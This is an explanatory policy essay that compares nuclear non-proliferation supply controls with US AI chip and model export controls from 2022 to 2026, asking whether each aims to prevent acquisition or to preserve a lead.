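# Preventing Acquisition or Preserving a Lead: What Nuclear Supply Controls Can Teach AI Chip Controls

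## What do nuclear and AI supply controls restrict?

Supply-side controls restrict the sale or transfer of the inputs to a technology. They are meant to keep foreign buyers from getting the means to build it, rather than to make them want it less. Since the 1970s, the states that export nuclear equipment have coordinated such controls to keep more countries from building an atomic bomb. Since October 2022, the United States has applied them to the advanced chips that companies use to train and run artificial intelligence, chiefly to slow China. Both sets of rules use lists of goods, licences and conditions on the buyer, and people who argue about chips often cite the nuclear rules as a precedent. But the aims differ, because nuclear exporters wanted to keep states from getting a first weapon, whereas China already builds capable AI and the United States wants to keep it behind.

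### Fissile material and enrichment

A state that wants a bomb needs a design, a core of fissile material (highly enriched uranium or plutonium), and explosives and electronics to set the core off. Most states could produce the design, according to the Carnegie Endowment's *Going Nuclear* (2001); American college students have drawn up plausible ones from unclassified information. The core is much harder to make. Matthew Bunn, a nuclear security specialist, estimated in testimony published on openparliament.ca that it took 90 percent or more of the Manhattan Project's work and money. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the UN body that inspects civilian nuclear sites, assumes that one bomb takes 25 kg of weapons-grade uranium or 8 kg of plutonium. Those amounts are a convention, and the Carnegie Endowment cites an estimate that a technically advanced state could build a bomb with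 5 kg of the uranium or 3 kg of plutonium.

Natural uranium is about 0.7 percent uranium-235, the isotope that sustains a chain reaction, and almost all the rest is uranium-238. Enrichment raises the share of uranium-235. Modern plants do this by spinning uranium as a gas in centrifuges. The slightly heavier uranium-238 drifts outward, and the gas near the axis, now richer in uranium-235, passes to the next machine. Each centrifuge enriches the gas only slightly, so a plant connects hundreds or thousands of them. Power reactors typically run on uranium enriched to about 5 percent, and weapon designers prefer about 93 percent, but the same machines can produce both.

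Reactor fuel has already had most of the enrichment needed for a bomb. Engineers measure enrichment effort in separative work units (SWU). In *On Enriched Uranium and (Iranian) Nuclear Bombs*, the physicist John Holdren calculates that making 1 kg of 93 percent uranium takes about 202 SWU from natural uranium, but only 58 from 19.7 kg of 5 percent reactor fuel, because 71 percent of the work has already been done. At 20 percent enrichment, about 90 percent of the work has been done, according to the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation's *Uranium Enrichment* (2021). One large power reactor needs some 146,000 SWU a year, the output of about 2,900 modern centrifuges. On Holdren's figures, the same centrifuges could enrich enough uranium for about 15 bombs a year of the simplest type, or roughly twice as many of a more efficient type.

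Selling reactor fuel is quite different from selling an enrichment plant. Klyman and Piliero (2024), in *AI and the A-bomb*, see a hard line between peaceful and military nuclear use, whereas the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation finds the line difficult to draw. How clear the line is depends on what is exported. A power reactor running on imported fuel leaves a state well short of a weapon, but a centrifuge plant need only be reconfigured to make weapons-grade uranium. Reactors also create plutonium inside their fuel. To use it in a weapon, a state must first separate it chemically in a reprocessing plant. This is easier than enrichment in principle, as the Union of Concerned Scientists' *Fissile Materials Basics* (2009) explains, but spent fuel is so radioactive that the work needs heavy shielding and remote handling.

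### The treaty and the suppliers

The legal basis for nuclear export controls is the 1968 *Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons* (NPT; text published by UNODA, the UN's disarmament office). It defines a nuclear-weapon state as one that exploded a nuclear device before 1 January 1967. Five countries qualify, including China. All other members promise never to make or acquire nuclear weapons, and they accept IAEA safeguards, which are accounting and inspections meant to reveal any diversion of material from peaceful use. In return, they keep a right to civilian nuclear technology, and the five promise to negotiate in good faith towards disarmament. Under Article III, no member may sell fissile material, or equipment specially designed to make it, to a non-nuclear-weapon state unless safeguards cover the material. A member may leave on three months' notice. Carl Robichaud, who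 funds work on nuclear risk, notes in Asterisk that nine countries have nuclear weapons today, so four countries besides the treaty's five have acquired them.

After India exploded a nuclear device in 1974, the main exporters concluded that a buyer could turn peaceful technology to military use. They formed the Nuclear Suppliers Group, which first met in 1975 (Reitmann 2025, *The Nuclear Suppliers Group*) and published its guidelines in 1978. Its 48 participating governments, which have included China since 2004, keep a "trigger list" of goods made specially for nuclear use. Selling any of these goods triggers a demand for safeguards in the buyer's country. In 1992, after Iraq had bought unlisted industrial goods and built listed items from them, the group added a second list for industrial goods that also have nuclear uses. The guidelines are not legally binding. Each government writes them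 into national law and decides its own licences, and the group has no mechanism for limiting supply. The group reports that almost all refusals have concerned countries with nuclear programmes outside safeguards. For most buyers, the nuclear regime therefore sets conditions on sales rather than preventing them.

### Chips and compute

Compute is the processing power used to train and run AI models. Most of it comes from specialised chips, above all graphics processing units (GPUs), which were first built to draw images in games. Del Sozzo, Fleming and colleagues (2026) explain in *How Much Progress Has There Been in NVIDIA Datacenter GPUs?* that GPUs suit AI because the core of the work is multiplying vectors and matrices, and a GPU can do many of these multiplications at once. A chip must also fetch data from memory quickly enough to keep its processors busy, and exchange results with neighbouring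 chips, so regulators consider memory and connections as well as arithmetic speed.

Developers use compute to train AI models and to run them. In training, they feed a model large amounts of data and adjust its parameters, the billions of numbers that determine its output, to improve that output. Training a frontier model, meaning one at or near the highest capability reached so far, takes months on thousands of linked chips. Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, estimates that training OpenAI's GPT-4 took about 2 × 10²⁵ arithmetic operations, 10,000 times the figure for GPT-2, its predecessor by two generations. Running the finished model is called inference. A single answer takes very little compute compared with training, but a company with many millions of users, or with software agents that work for hours at a time, needs a great deal of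 hardware for inference alone. A shortage of chips can therefore limit both how good a model a company can train and how widely it can deploy that model.

Producing a chip involves several kinds of firm. Nvidia, AMD and Intel design GPUs. TSMC, a Taiwanese foundry, manufactures Nvidia's designs by etching circuits onto silicon wafers. Memory makers supply the stacks of fast memory beside the processor, and assembly-and-test companies package and check the parts. The foundries depend on toolmakers. The best known is ASML of the Netherlands, whose lithography machines project the circuit pattern onto the wafer, and other firms build the equipment that deposits and removes layers of material. A government can apply controls at any of these points, by restricting finished chips or the tools another country would use to make its own.

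In September 2024, Belfield counted one to three companies at many steps of the AI supply chain, compared with 6 to 59 manufacturers worldwide for each of the dual-use goods on the Nuclear Suppliers Group's list. By that measure, chips look easier to control than nuclear equipment. But they are harder to control in another respect, because a buyer can rent a chip without importing it. For example, a Beijing company can train a model over the internet on hardware in Malaysia. The latest American rule, in force since 19 November 2026, addresses this by requiring a licence for chips bound for any data centre in the world that provides significant compute to Chinese-headquartered companies, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026).

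### How export licensing works

An export licence is a government's permission to send a particular item to a particular recipient. In the United States, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the Commerce Department, runs the licensing of chip exports. A licence requirement obliges the seller to apply for permission but does not ban the export. The outcome of an application depends largely on the review policy BIS has set for that item and destination. Under a presumption of denial, officials start from refusal and the applicant has to persuade them otherwise. In case-by-case review, officials weigh each application on its facts without that presumption, and may still refuse.

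In January 2026, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* moved Nvidia's H200 chip, and others of similar or lower performance, from a presumption of denial to case-by-case review for buyers in China. The change covers chips that score below 21,000 on "total processing performance", a measure that combines a chip's speed with the precision of its arithmetic, and that fall under a limit on memory bandwidth. The exporter must certify, among other things, that American customers will face no delay, that an independent American laboratory will test the shipment, and that the buyer will screen anyone who uses the chips remotely. Faster chips stayed under the presumption of denial.

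Sales of the H200 to Chinese-owned companies outside China faced a presumption of denial. An exporter could get case-by-case review for a sale to a data centre in Shanghai but face a presumption of denial for a sale to the same company's data centre in Singapore. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Guidance Regarding Enforcement of License Requirements for Advanced Computing Items* (2026) repeated that sales to Chinese-owned companies outside China had needed a licence since November 2023.

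In *BIS Opens Door for Nvidia H200 & AMD MI325X Exports to China*, a lawyer's note on the January change, Loveless describes the old presumption of denial as automatic rejection for most applications. That is looser than the legal meaning but probably close to how exporters saw it. BIS expected about 100 more applications a year under the new policy, because companies are more likely to apply when they have a chance of approval. A presumption of denial therefore stops some sales before anyone applies, so counts of refused licences will understate its effect.

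### Two aims

Preventing acquisition means keeping a state below a fixed threshold. For nuclear weapons, the threshold is a first bomb or, one step earlier, enough fissile material to make one. The control succeeds as long as the state stays below that threshold, regardless of how far ahead the established nuclear powers are.

Preserving a lead means keeping a rival behind, whatever level of capability the rival reaches. Success depends on the gap between the leader's capability and the rival's, both of which change. One way to measure this gap is the lag, the time between the leader reaching a level of capability and the rival reaching it.

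Suppose a leader gains one level of capability each year, a rival reaches each level two years later, and someone has set the threshold at level 5.

| Year | Leader's level | Rival's level | Rival still below level 5? | Rival still two years behind? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 4 | 2 | Yes | Yes |
| 7 | 7 | 5 | No | Yes |
| 10 | 10 | 8 | No | Yes |
| 20 | 20 | 18 | No | Yes |

The control fails in year 7 if its goal is to keep the rival below the threshold, and it stays failed unless the rival gives up the capability, as South Africa did when it dismantled its six warheads. Raising the threshold to level 50 would only delay the failure until year 52, because the rival eventually gets everything the leader had. If the goal is to preserve the lead, the same control succeeds in every year of the table.

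Conversely, the leader could lose its lead without anyone crossing the threshold, if it stalled at level 4 and the rival caught up.

Controls on either technology could in principle aim to prevent acquisition or to preserve a lead. Belfield proposes a "Secure Chips Agreement" under which countries without certified regulation of frontier AI could not import the most advanced chips, which is close to a threshold rule for AI. Robichaud distinguishes the "horizontal" spread of nuclear weapons to new states from the "vertical" growth of existing arsenals, and judges that governments had less success limiting vertical growth. American chip policy towards China is more like an attempt to limit vertical growth.

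The difference shows in the limits officials set. The IAEA's figure of 25 kg of uranium is the same for every state, regardless of what other states hold. One of the January 2026 conditions, by contrast, caps shipments of each chip model to China at half the quantity shipped to customers in the United States. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) explained that it did not want the destination's computing capabilities to exceed America's. The performance ceiling of 21,000 is more like a nuclear threshold, but it becomes stricter relative to the best chips as they improve, even if BIS never changes it. Del Sozzo and colleagues found that the speed of Nvidia's data-centre chips, in the 16-bit arithmetic common in AI, doubles about every 1.43 years. At that pace, a chip that is half as fast as the best available would be an eighth as fast in a little under three years.

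## What have governments said these controls are for?

Since 1968, governments have consistently said that nuclear export controls are meant to stop more states from getting the bomb. American officials say they control chips to stay ahead of China, but they have changed their minds since 2022 about how far ahead they want to be. In June 2026, the Commerce Department also used its export powers to keep two AI models from all foreigners, a restriction that lasted less than three weeks.

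### No new nuclear-weapon states

In Article II of the NPT, most members promise never to acquire nuclear weapons. In Article I, the five recognised nuclear-weapon states promise not to hand such weapons to "any recipient whatsoever" and not to help any non-nuclear-weapon state make them. The five may still help one another, as the United States has long helped Britain, and neither article limits how many weapons they build or how advanced those weapons are. They also promise to negotiate towards disarmament, but no export control backs that promise.

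The Nuclear Suppliers Group had the same purpose. India had made the plutonium for its 1974 test in a research reactor that Canada supplied for peaceful use, and the exporters wanted to stop civilian sales from contributing to another such explosion. Their main conditions applied to sales to non-nuclear-weapon states. The United States and the Soviet Union both helped found the group, and the world's stock of warheads kept growing until the mid-1980s, but that growth was not a failure by the group's own standard.

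### "As large of a lead as possible"

In September 2022, three weeks before the first chip rules, President Biden's national security adviser, Jake Sullivan, described the American aim in a speech (*Remarks by National Security Advisor Jake Sullivan*, 2022). He said the United States had previously tried to keep a "relative" advantage over competitors in certain key technologies, using a "sliding scale" on which staying a couple of generations ahead was enough. He thought this was no longer enough for technologies as basic as advanced logic and memory chips, where the country had to keep "as large of a lead as possible".

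The two policies have different effects over time. Suppose chips double in speed every two years. If the seller exports only chips that are at least four years old, the buyer's best import is always a quarter as fast as the seller's best chip. If the seller instead exports nothing faster than today's four-year-old chip, the buyer's best import falls to an eighth of the speed of the seller's best after two years and a sixteenth after four. A fixed limit can therefore help a seller that wants its lead to grow.

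On 7 October 2022, BIS set limits of this fixed kind. It required licences to send China chips that exceeded set levels of both processing speed and data transfer between chips. It also restricted tools and American expertise for Chinese factories making advanced logic and memory chips. In an early 2026 interview with The Wire China, Sullivan pointed out that China could still buy many chips for games, electronics and other commercial uses. Even before ChatGPT, he and his colleagues had believed that AI would change almost everything and that compute would determine who led in it, so they had decided against selling China chips just one generation behind the best.

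Sullivan also called the policy a "small yard" with a "high fence", meaning strict limits on a few technologies with military uses and open trade in the rest. Klumpp and Hensing (2024), in *"As Large of a Lead as Possible"?*, argue that the September phrase describes the Biden policy better. In their view, a maximum lead was never easy to combine with narrowly targeted restrictions, partly because the civilian and military uses of such basic technologies are hard to separate. They also point out that a country can extend its lead by holding its rival back or by advancing faster itself. Sullivan's speech covered both, presenting export controls alongside $52 billion for the American chip industry, efforts to attract foreign scientists, and closer work with allies.

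Sullivan did accept some limits on the pursuit of a lead. According to the Carnegie Endowment (2026), Biden's officials wanted to preserve American advantages while avoiding war, and did not seek dominance. Sullivan told The Wire China that the small yard was meant partly to signal restraint and discourage China from retaliating. But in his 2022 speech he had also raised a more hostile aim than staying ahead of rivals. He praised the restrictions on Russia after its invasion of Ukraine, and said that export controls could impose costs on adversaries and even degrade their forces over time.

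### How the rules changed

The table lists the main American decisions since that speech, including one that concerned AI models rather than chips.

| Date | Decision | Effect on exports |
|---|---|---|
| October 2022 | Licences for advanced chips and chipmaking tools going to China | Tighter |
| November 2023 | Licences for chip sales to Chinese-owned companies outside China | Tighter |
| January 2025 | AI Diffusion Rule: worldwide licences for advanced chips, and controls on some models | Tighter on paper |
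| April 2025 | Licences for Nvidia's H20, a chip made for China | Tighter |
| May 2025 | BIS declines to enforce the Diffusion Rule | Looser |
| July 2025 | The administration agrees to license H20 sales | Looser |
| January 2026 | Case-by-case review for H200 sales to China | Looser |
| May 2026 | Guidance on Chinese-owned companies abroad | Confirms the 2023 rule |
| June 2026 | Licences for foreign access to Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models | Tighter, then withdrawn |
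| November 2026 | Licences for chips in foreign data centres that serve Chinese companies | Tighter |

The Biden administration tried to govern chip exports to the whole world with the Diffusion Rule. Close allies would have bought chips fairly freely, most other countries would have faced limits on quantity, and China would have stayed shut out. The rule also covered the weights (the trained parameters) of some advanced models. It was closer to the nuclear system than earlier chip controls were, because a country's access would have depended on which group it belonged to and what conditions it accepted.

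In May 2025, the Trump administration announced that it would drop the rule. The Commerce Department explained that the rule "would have stifled American innovation" (quoted in Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"*, 2026). According to Morrison Foerster, industry and American allies had also protested against the rule. BIS promised a replacement but did not fully describe it.

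The US government reversed its position on Nvidia's H20 within three months. Nvidia had designed the chip to stay below the limits that BIS tightened in October 2023. In April 2025, the government told the company that the H20 needed a licence anyway, citing the risk that China would use it in a supercomputer. In July, the government agreed to grant licences. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said on CNBC that the H20 was only Nvidia's fourth-best chip, and that the United States wanted to stay a step ahead of what China could build so that Chinese developers kept buying American chips. Whereas Sullivan had judged exports against America's best chip, Lutnick judged them against China's best, which implies that the limit should rise whenever Chinese chipmakers improve.

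### The H200 rule of January 2026

President Trump announced in December 2025 that Nvidia could sell the H200 to approved customers in China, with a quarter of the proceeds going to the US government. The H200 is much more powerful than the H20 and one generation behind Nvidia's Blackwell chips. The Bureau of Industry and Security changed the licensing policy in January, saying the purpose was to maintain America's "technological superiority" and secure the benefits of leadership in AI. Sullivan could have endorsed that purpose, but he opposed the decision, telling The Wire China that his policy would not have allowed H200 sales and that the chip solved China's biggest problem in frontier AI, its shortage of compute.

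Besides the speed limit of 21,000, the rule caps a chip's total memory bandwidth at 6,500 gigabytes a second, and it covers only chips already on sale in the United States. Exporters must certify that making chips for China will not take factory capacity from similar or better chips for American users. They must also list any remote users that are based in, or have owners in, eight countries, including China, Russia and Iran. The easier review applies only to exports from the United States itself. An H200 made in Taiwan must therefore pass through the United States, where a laboratory tests a sample from each batch, before it can go to China on these terms.

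The limit of half the American volume applies to each product separately. If American customers had taken a million H200s, China could receive up to 500,000. The United States would also have all its Blackwell chips, so its overall advantage would exceed two to one if China relied on these imports alone. Chips that China makes itself, rents abroad or smuggles in do not count towards the limit.

The rule is therefore close to the sliding scale that Sullivan rejected. If China reached 90 percent of America's compute, BIS would still have met its aim of keeping China behind, but a policy of keeping the largest possible lead would have failed badly.

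### Chinese companies outside China

The next two decisions concerned compute that Chinese companies use abroad. The first came in the May 2026 guidance from the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS). BIS explained that the Diffusion Rule had moved the 2023 requirement on sales to Chinese-owned companies outside China into a new section of the regulations. So when BIS stopped enforcing the Diffusion Rule, exporters asked whether the 2023 requirement still applied. BIS said it did, but let genuine data-centre operators keep using the chips they already had until further notice.

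Chinese companies could still rent chips abroad. In November, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) moved to restrict these rentals with *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), which follows an executive order in calling artificial intelligence "super intelligence." BIS wrote that it wanted to stop companies from China and other arms-embargoed countries from training advanced models on American chips abroad, because such models could help with weapons, cyberattacks and disinformation.

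The rule applies to the chips rather than to remote use of them, and covers exporters who know that a data centre will provide "significant" compute to such companies. Morrison Foerster gives the threshold as a total processing performance of 12 million, counted across linked data centres. About 570 chips rated at the January limit of 21,000 would reach it, far fewer than a company needs to train a frontier model. Data centres that already provide this much have 90 days from 19 November to get a licence, or they "face future export restrictions".

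BIS exempted online shops' and social media companies' recommendation systems on the grounds that these systems do not pose the same threat. It also required licences for advanced chips sent to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, where it saw a high risk of diversion, except for chips going to American-owned companies that meet reporting requirements. BIS will review applications to supply the data centres case by case. The January rule had kept a presumption of denial for sales to Chinese-owned companies abroad, so the regulations now treat renting more leniently than buying.

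In the same document, BIS formally repealed most of the Diffusion Rule, including its controls on model weights. Five months earlier, the Commerce Department, which oversees BIS, had restricted two models by other means.

### The Mythos and Fable letter

Anthropic, the American developer of the Claude models, had withheld its Mythos models from wide release because of their hacking ability. On 9 June 2026, it released Fable 5, a public version with safeguards against hacking. On 12 June, Lutnick sent the company a letter requiring a licence to export Mythos or Fable "to any destination worldwide or to any 'foreign person' wherever located", according to News Times' *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026). The order covered a Canadian customer, a French student in Boston and Anthropic's own foreign employees. The company could not separate foreigners from Americans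 at short notice, so it shut off both models for everyone.

Lutnick's stated reason was the risk that military intelligence users in China, Russia or other countries of concern would obtain the models, according to Dawn's *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026). Anthropic understood that the government had learned of a way around Fable's safeguards. In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026), Anthropic said that the demonstration it had reviewed exposed only a few minor, previously known software flaws, and that other public models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5, could do the same.

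The letter, a private "is-informed" notice telling one company that it needs a licence, was new in law as well as in scope. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) explains that BIS had said in three advisory opinions between 2009 and 2014 that using software remotely is not an export. Congress was considering a bill to give BIS power over remote access, which suggests that legislators thought BIS lacked it. The firm found a factual basis for fearing misuse by foreign military intelligence, but no precedent for responding with a licence requirement for every foreign person. A company that used Fable and had employees in Canada sued to overturn the order.

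The government eased the controls in two steps. On 26 June, Lutnick exempted a list of approved organisations, their foreign employees and Anthropic's foreign employees from the Mythos requirement, according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026). On 30 June, he withdrew the controls on both models. Anthropic restored Fable with new filters that blocked more cybersecurity tasks, and promised to give the government access to future models before release, according to Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions* (2026). Mythos returned only to American organisations at first. Anthropic said it would coordinate with the government on access for foreign partners, according to MLex's *Anthropic says US government lifts export controls on Fable 5, Mythos 5* (2026).

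A rule that covers every foreign person is more like preventing acquisition than preserving a lead. The United States doesn't need to keep a model from Canadians to stay ahead of China. A universal rule makes more sense if the capability itself is the danger, in this case the ability to find unknown software flaws and write code to exploit them, and if any foreign user might pass it on. Article I of the NPT is just as broad, since it forbids giving a bomb to allies as well as enemies. The controls also ended in a way that resembles nuclear trade, where the supplier sells once safeguards are in place.

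The comparison has limits. Lutnick named particular adversaries, and may have chosen a worldwide rule only because those adversaries could reach the models from anywhere. His letter also denied foreigners the use of a model but did not affect their ability to build one. A threshold works only if no other supplier sells anything above it. If Anthropic was right about GPT-5.5, foreigners could still get the capability shown in the demonstration from another American company.

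### One aim or several?

Critics see no consistent aim in these decisions. Just Security contrasts the June letter with the administration's earlier "hands off" approach to American AI models. Sullivan told The Wire China that he was surprised when the second Trump administration loosened the chip controls. He had expected it to keep refining them, partly because the first Trump administration had begun the policy by blocking sales of ASML's most advanced lithography machines to China. At a House hearing in July, reported by S&P Global (2026), the Democrat Gregory Meeks complained that the government increasingly made major policy through private letters to single companies. The Republican Keith Self asked whether Congress should examine the agency's policies instead of paying for more enforcement.

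The administration appears to have been divided. Hindustan Times' *US tightens AI chip export restrictions ahead of Trump's visit to China* (2026) reported disagreement among officials over foreign chip sales when the November rule came out. *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), the bureau's announcement, stated that the Treasury and the National Security Council had directed and written the rule. This is an odd statement for an agency to make about its own regulation, and it is consistent with the reports of a dispute.

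Officials nevertheless describe a single policy. In the same announcement, BIS said the United States wanted the world to adopt American technology for legitimate commercial purposes, while keeping sensitive technology from those who would use it against American security. It called the November rule "a logical extension of existing controls", because a company that needs a licence to buy a chip should not escape the requirement by renting one. Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, told the July hearing that the Anthropic letter rested on the government's own assessment of the risks of spreading the model. He expected more rules on frontier models, but did not think more regulation "equates to more national security".

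This account explains the chip controls better than the model controls. A limit on China's H200 purchases does little if Chinese companies can rent any number of better chips in Malaysia, so the November rule makes the January limit more effective. Morrison Foerster, which advises companies on these rules, sees a clear long-term trend since 2022 towards limiting Chinese companies' access to compute, despite "fits and starts". The January decision is the hardest to fit into that trend. It fits a policy of preserving a lead only if the government now accepts a smaller lead than Sullivan wanted. The Anthropic letter reflects a different kind of policy, in which the government judges a capability too dangerous to export to anyone without safeguards.

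Sullivan never said how large a lead was possible, and in January BIS gave only a minimum, which was that China should not overtake the United States.

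## Why is one bomb decisive when one AI model is not?

A state's first nuclear weapon changes what other states dare do to it, even if the weapon is old and crude. A first AI model changes much less, because most of its value depends on how well it performs. Michael Horowitz and Lauren Kahn, who study military technology, make this argument in *Nuclear Non-Proliferation Is the Wrong Framework for AI Governance* (AI Frontiers, 2025), describing the bomb's strategic value as binary and AI's as continuous. That would explain why governments set a fixed limit for nuclear technology and a moving one for AI. But nuclear weapons also vary in capability, and a few AI capabilities may be more like a first bomb than like ordinary technical progress. These would also be harder to withhold than fissile material, because the cost of reaching any given level of AI falls very quickly.

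### The first bomb and the thousandth

In June 2025, just after Israel and the United States bombed Iran's enrichment sites at Natanz and Fordow, Horowitz and Kahn cited the strikes as evidence of how much even the oldest and simplest nuclear weapon matters. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) notes that the United States also considered crippling China's nuclear programme in the early 1960s. Attacking a state is far riskier once it can retaliate with a nuclear weapon, so the pressure to act is greatest before it has its first bomb.

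Unlike nuclear weapons, AI has no clear line between having it and not having it. Horowitz and Kahn liken it to aircraft carriers, machine guns and electricity, whose early versions gave no lasting advantage. A 1945 bomb would still destroy a city, but few governments would fear a rival whose best language model dated from 2020. AI also has many uses, from logistics to intelligence analysis, and each becomes practical at a different level of performance, so the combined benefit grows fairly gradually as AI improves.

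Nuclear capability also comes in degrees, so the binary picture is too simple. Japan enriches uranium and owns tonnes of separated plutonium, so it could probably build a bomb much sooner than a state starting from nothing. Breakout time, the time a state would need to make enough weapons-grade material for one bomb, can shrink from years to weeks before the state has a weapon. Bombs also vary in destructive power. The Hiroshima bomb had the force of about 15,000 tonnes of TNT, and the first large thermonuclear test, in 1952, had nearly 700 times as much. A state also needs a missile or aircraft to deliver its weapon, and Klyman and Piliero point out that exporters restrict these separately, through the Missile Technology Control Regime. A state with a few bombs at known sites could also lose them all in a surprise attack, which is one reason the larger powers put theirs on submarines.

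These differences matter most between states that already have weapons, and they matter less once each side can destroy the other after absorbing a first strike. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 works that draw on the nuclear record, one of which argues that the NPT became possible only after the superpowers were mutually vulnerable in this way and found a shared interest in limiting further spread. The value of a nuclear arsenal therefore rises steeply with the first bomb, keeps rising for a while and then levels off. Horowitz and Kahn's argument holds in a weaker form, in which the first bomb brings the largest gain but not the only one.

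In some uses, the benefits of better AI level off. Klyman and Piliero list "advantages that don't plateau" among AI's differences from the bomb, which would make a lead in AI worth having at every level of capability. But programs that read handwritten digits have been over 99 percent accurate since the early 2000s, so a better one is worth almost nothing. Horowitz and Kahn themselves raise the possibility that openly available models will be good enough for most business uses and core military functions. If they are, the leader would gain little from being ahead in those uses.

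### AI capabilities that may work like a first bomb

A smooth rise in performance can hide a sudden change in what a model can do. *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (Pilz, Heim and Brown, 2023) defines performance as a measured score, such as accuracy in predicting the next word, and capabilities as the problems a model can solve. Language models improved steadily at prediction, but became able to add three-digit numbers over a fairly small increase in compute. Pilz, Heim and Brown add that even these jumps are mostly gradual when examined closely.

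An AI model that crosses a threshold in its ability to add numbers endangers nobody. Hendrycks and colleagues propose limiting the spread of a technology when its misuse could cause a catastrophe and attackers have the advantage over defenders. Whether attackers have that advantage determines whether an AI capability resembles a bomb. An old model stays dangerous, as an old bomb does, unless defenders with better models can defeat attackers who use it. If they can, the old model stops being dangerous as the best models improve.

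Biological weapons are the clearest candidate for an exception, where one AI model could be decisive. In 1995, the Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo released the nerve agent sarin on the Tokyo subway, killing 13 people and injuring more than 5,000, despite its limited expertise. Hendrycks and colleagues fear that AI could give a similar group the knowledge to make a pathogen, which would spread by itself while doctors looked for a treatment. They reported in 2025 that some models without safeguards already outperformed experts on many virology tests. Horowitz and Kahn answered that the danger might still be hypothetical, and that AI is only one of several things that make such weapons easier to build. Another is a larger supply of physics PhDs, which governments do not regulate like weapons.

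Test scores do not measure how much a model helps someone who must also grow, store and release a pathogen, so nobody can say exactly where the threshold lies. But if there is one, it is absolute, because a terrorist group does not need a better model than America's. A dangerous model also may not need many chips. According to Pilz and colleagues, training AlphaFold, which predicts the structure of proteins, took about a thousandth of the compute used to train the language model GPT-3. Limits on large chip purchases would do little to stop someone from training a specialised model with that little compute.

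Hacking is a mixed case, because a model that finds software flaws can also help the software's owner fix them. Browsers such as Chrome get frequent updates, so defenders who have the best model first could stay ahead of attackers. Power grids and water plants may run unpatched software for years or even decades, because they cannot stop for repairs or the developer has gone out of business. An attacker needs only one unfixed flaw. A lead could therefore be enough to protect browsers, while protecting infrastructure could require keeping attackers below a capability threshold. After the June 2026 controls, American organisations regained access to Mythos first, which gave them a head start over other users.

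The third candidate is AI that automates AI research. Hendrycks and colleagues imagine 10,000 copies of a model that does world-class research at 100 times human speed. Even if overall progress became only ten times faster, a developer could do a decade of work in a year. If its rival kept to the old pace, the developer's lead would grow by nine years of ordinary progress every year. A small lead at the right moment could become permanent. Horowitz and Kahn concede that superintelligence, AI far better than people at almost everything, could have such a binary effect, but they call the concept ambiguous and unproven.

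Whether progress would keep accelerating depends partly on how much further improvement each gain in research effort produces. *The least understood driver of AI progress*, a review of the evidence by the research group Epoch AI, describes a measure of these returns. If it is above one, each round of improvement speeds up the next, and if it is below one, the process fades. Existing estimates fall on both sides of one and largely ignore the possibility that new methods only bring gains with more compute. If that is a serious constraint, the acceleration will be slower, and the country with more chips will have a larger advantage.

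### The falling cost of a fixed capability

A fixed threshold is easiest to defend when the required input stays scarce. In AI, the input needed to reach a given level of performance keeps shrinking. Pilz and colleagues describe performance as *p = f(i)*, where *i* is the money spent on training compute and *f* reflects both how much computing a dollar buys and how much performance an algorithm gets from it. As chips and algorithms improve, the same spending yields higher performance.

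This has two effects. The access effect is that a given level of performance costs less, so more developers can reach it. For example, training a program to classify images with 93 percent accuracy on a standard test cost over $1,000 in 2017 and $5 in 2021. The performance effect is that a given budget buys a better model, so the developer with the largest budget usually reaches new levels first.

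*AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* (Roodman and Bye, Epoch AI, 2026) estimates that the cost of reaching a given score on tests of mathematics, science and games has fallen about 13-fold a year. The table applies that rate to a capability that first costs $100 million. The middle column shows the access effect, and the last column shows the performance effect.

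| Years after first reaching the capability | Cost of reaching it | What $100 million buys, valued at the original prices |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | $100 million | $100 million |
| 1 | $7.7 million | $1.3 billion |
| 2 | $600,000 | $17 billion |
| 3 | $46,000 | $220 billion |

The 13-fold figure measures the cost of running models on test questions, not of training them. It is also an average. Costs fall about 75-fold a year when a level of performance is new, but only 4.7-fold a year two years later. Roodman and Bye suspect that companies charge a premium for a new capability until competitors arrive, so part of the early fall may reflect shrinking profits rather than better technology.

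The Epoch AI review's guess is that the training compute needed for a given capability falls about tenfold a year, with an 80 percent chance that the true figure is between 2 and 50. Pilz and colleagues report that the computing a dollar buys has doubled about every two years. Together, these rates would cut the cost of a $100 million training run to $500,000 after two years, close to the figure in the table. But Epoch AI's range allows anything from $20,000 to $12.5 million. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) gives a lower range for algorithmic progress, 2- to 6-fold a year. At the upper end of that range, the same run would still cost about $1.4 million.

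The amount of fissile material needed for a bomb has not fallen in a similar way. If the IAEA's figure of 25 kg of uranium for one bomb shrank 13-fold a year, it would be about 150 grams after two years, and inspectors would have to look for quantities that fit in a pocket. Limits on AI compute face this problem. The November 2026 rule on foreign data centres applies at or above roughly 570 chips, if each chip runs at the speed set by the January limit. If the compute needed for a training run fell tenfold a year, a run that now needs 57,000 such chips would need 570 two years later to finish in the same number of days.

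The leader can keep its lead even as a poorer lab passes every fixed threshold. Suppose two labs have constant budgets and equal access to better methods, and one spends a thirteenth as much as the other. At the rate in the table, the poorer lab always reaches each level a year after the richer one. In general, the lag in years is the logarithm of the ratio between their budgets divided by the logarithm of the annual efficiency gain. A lab with a hundredth of the leader's budget would be about 1.8 years behind.

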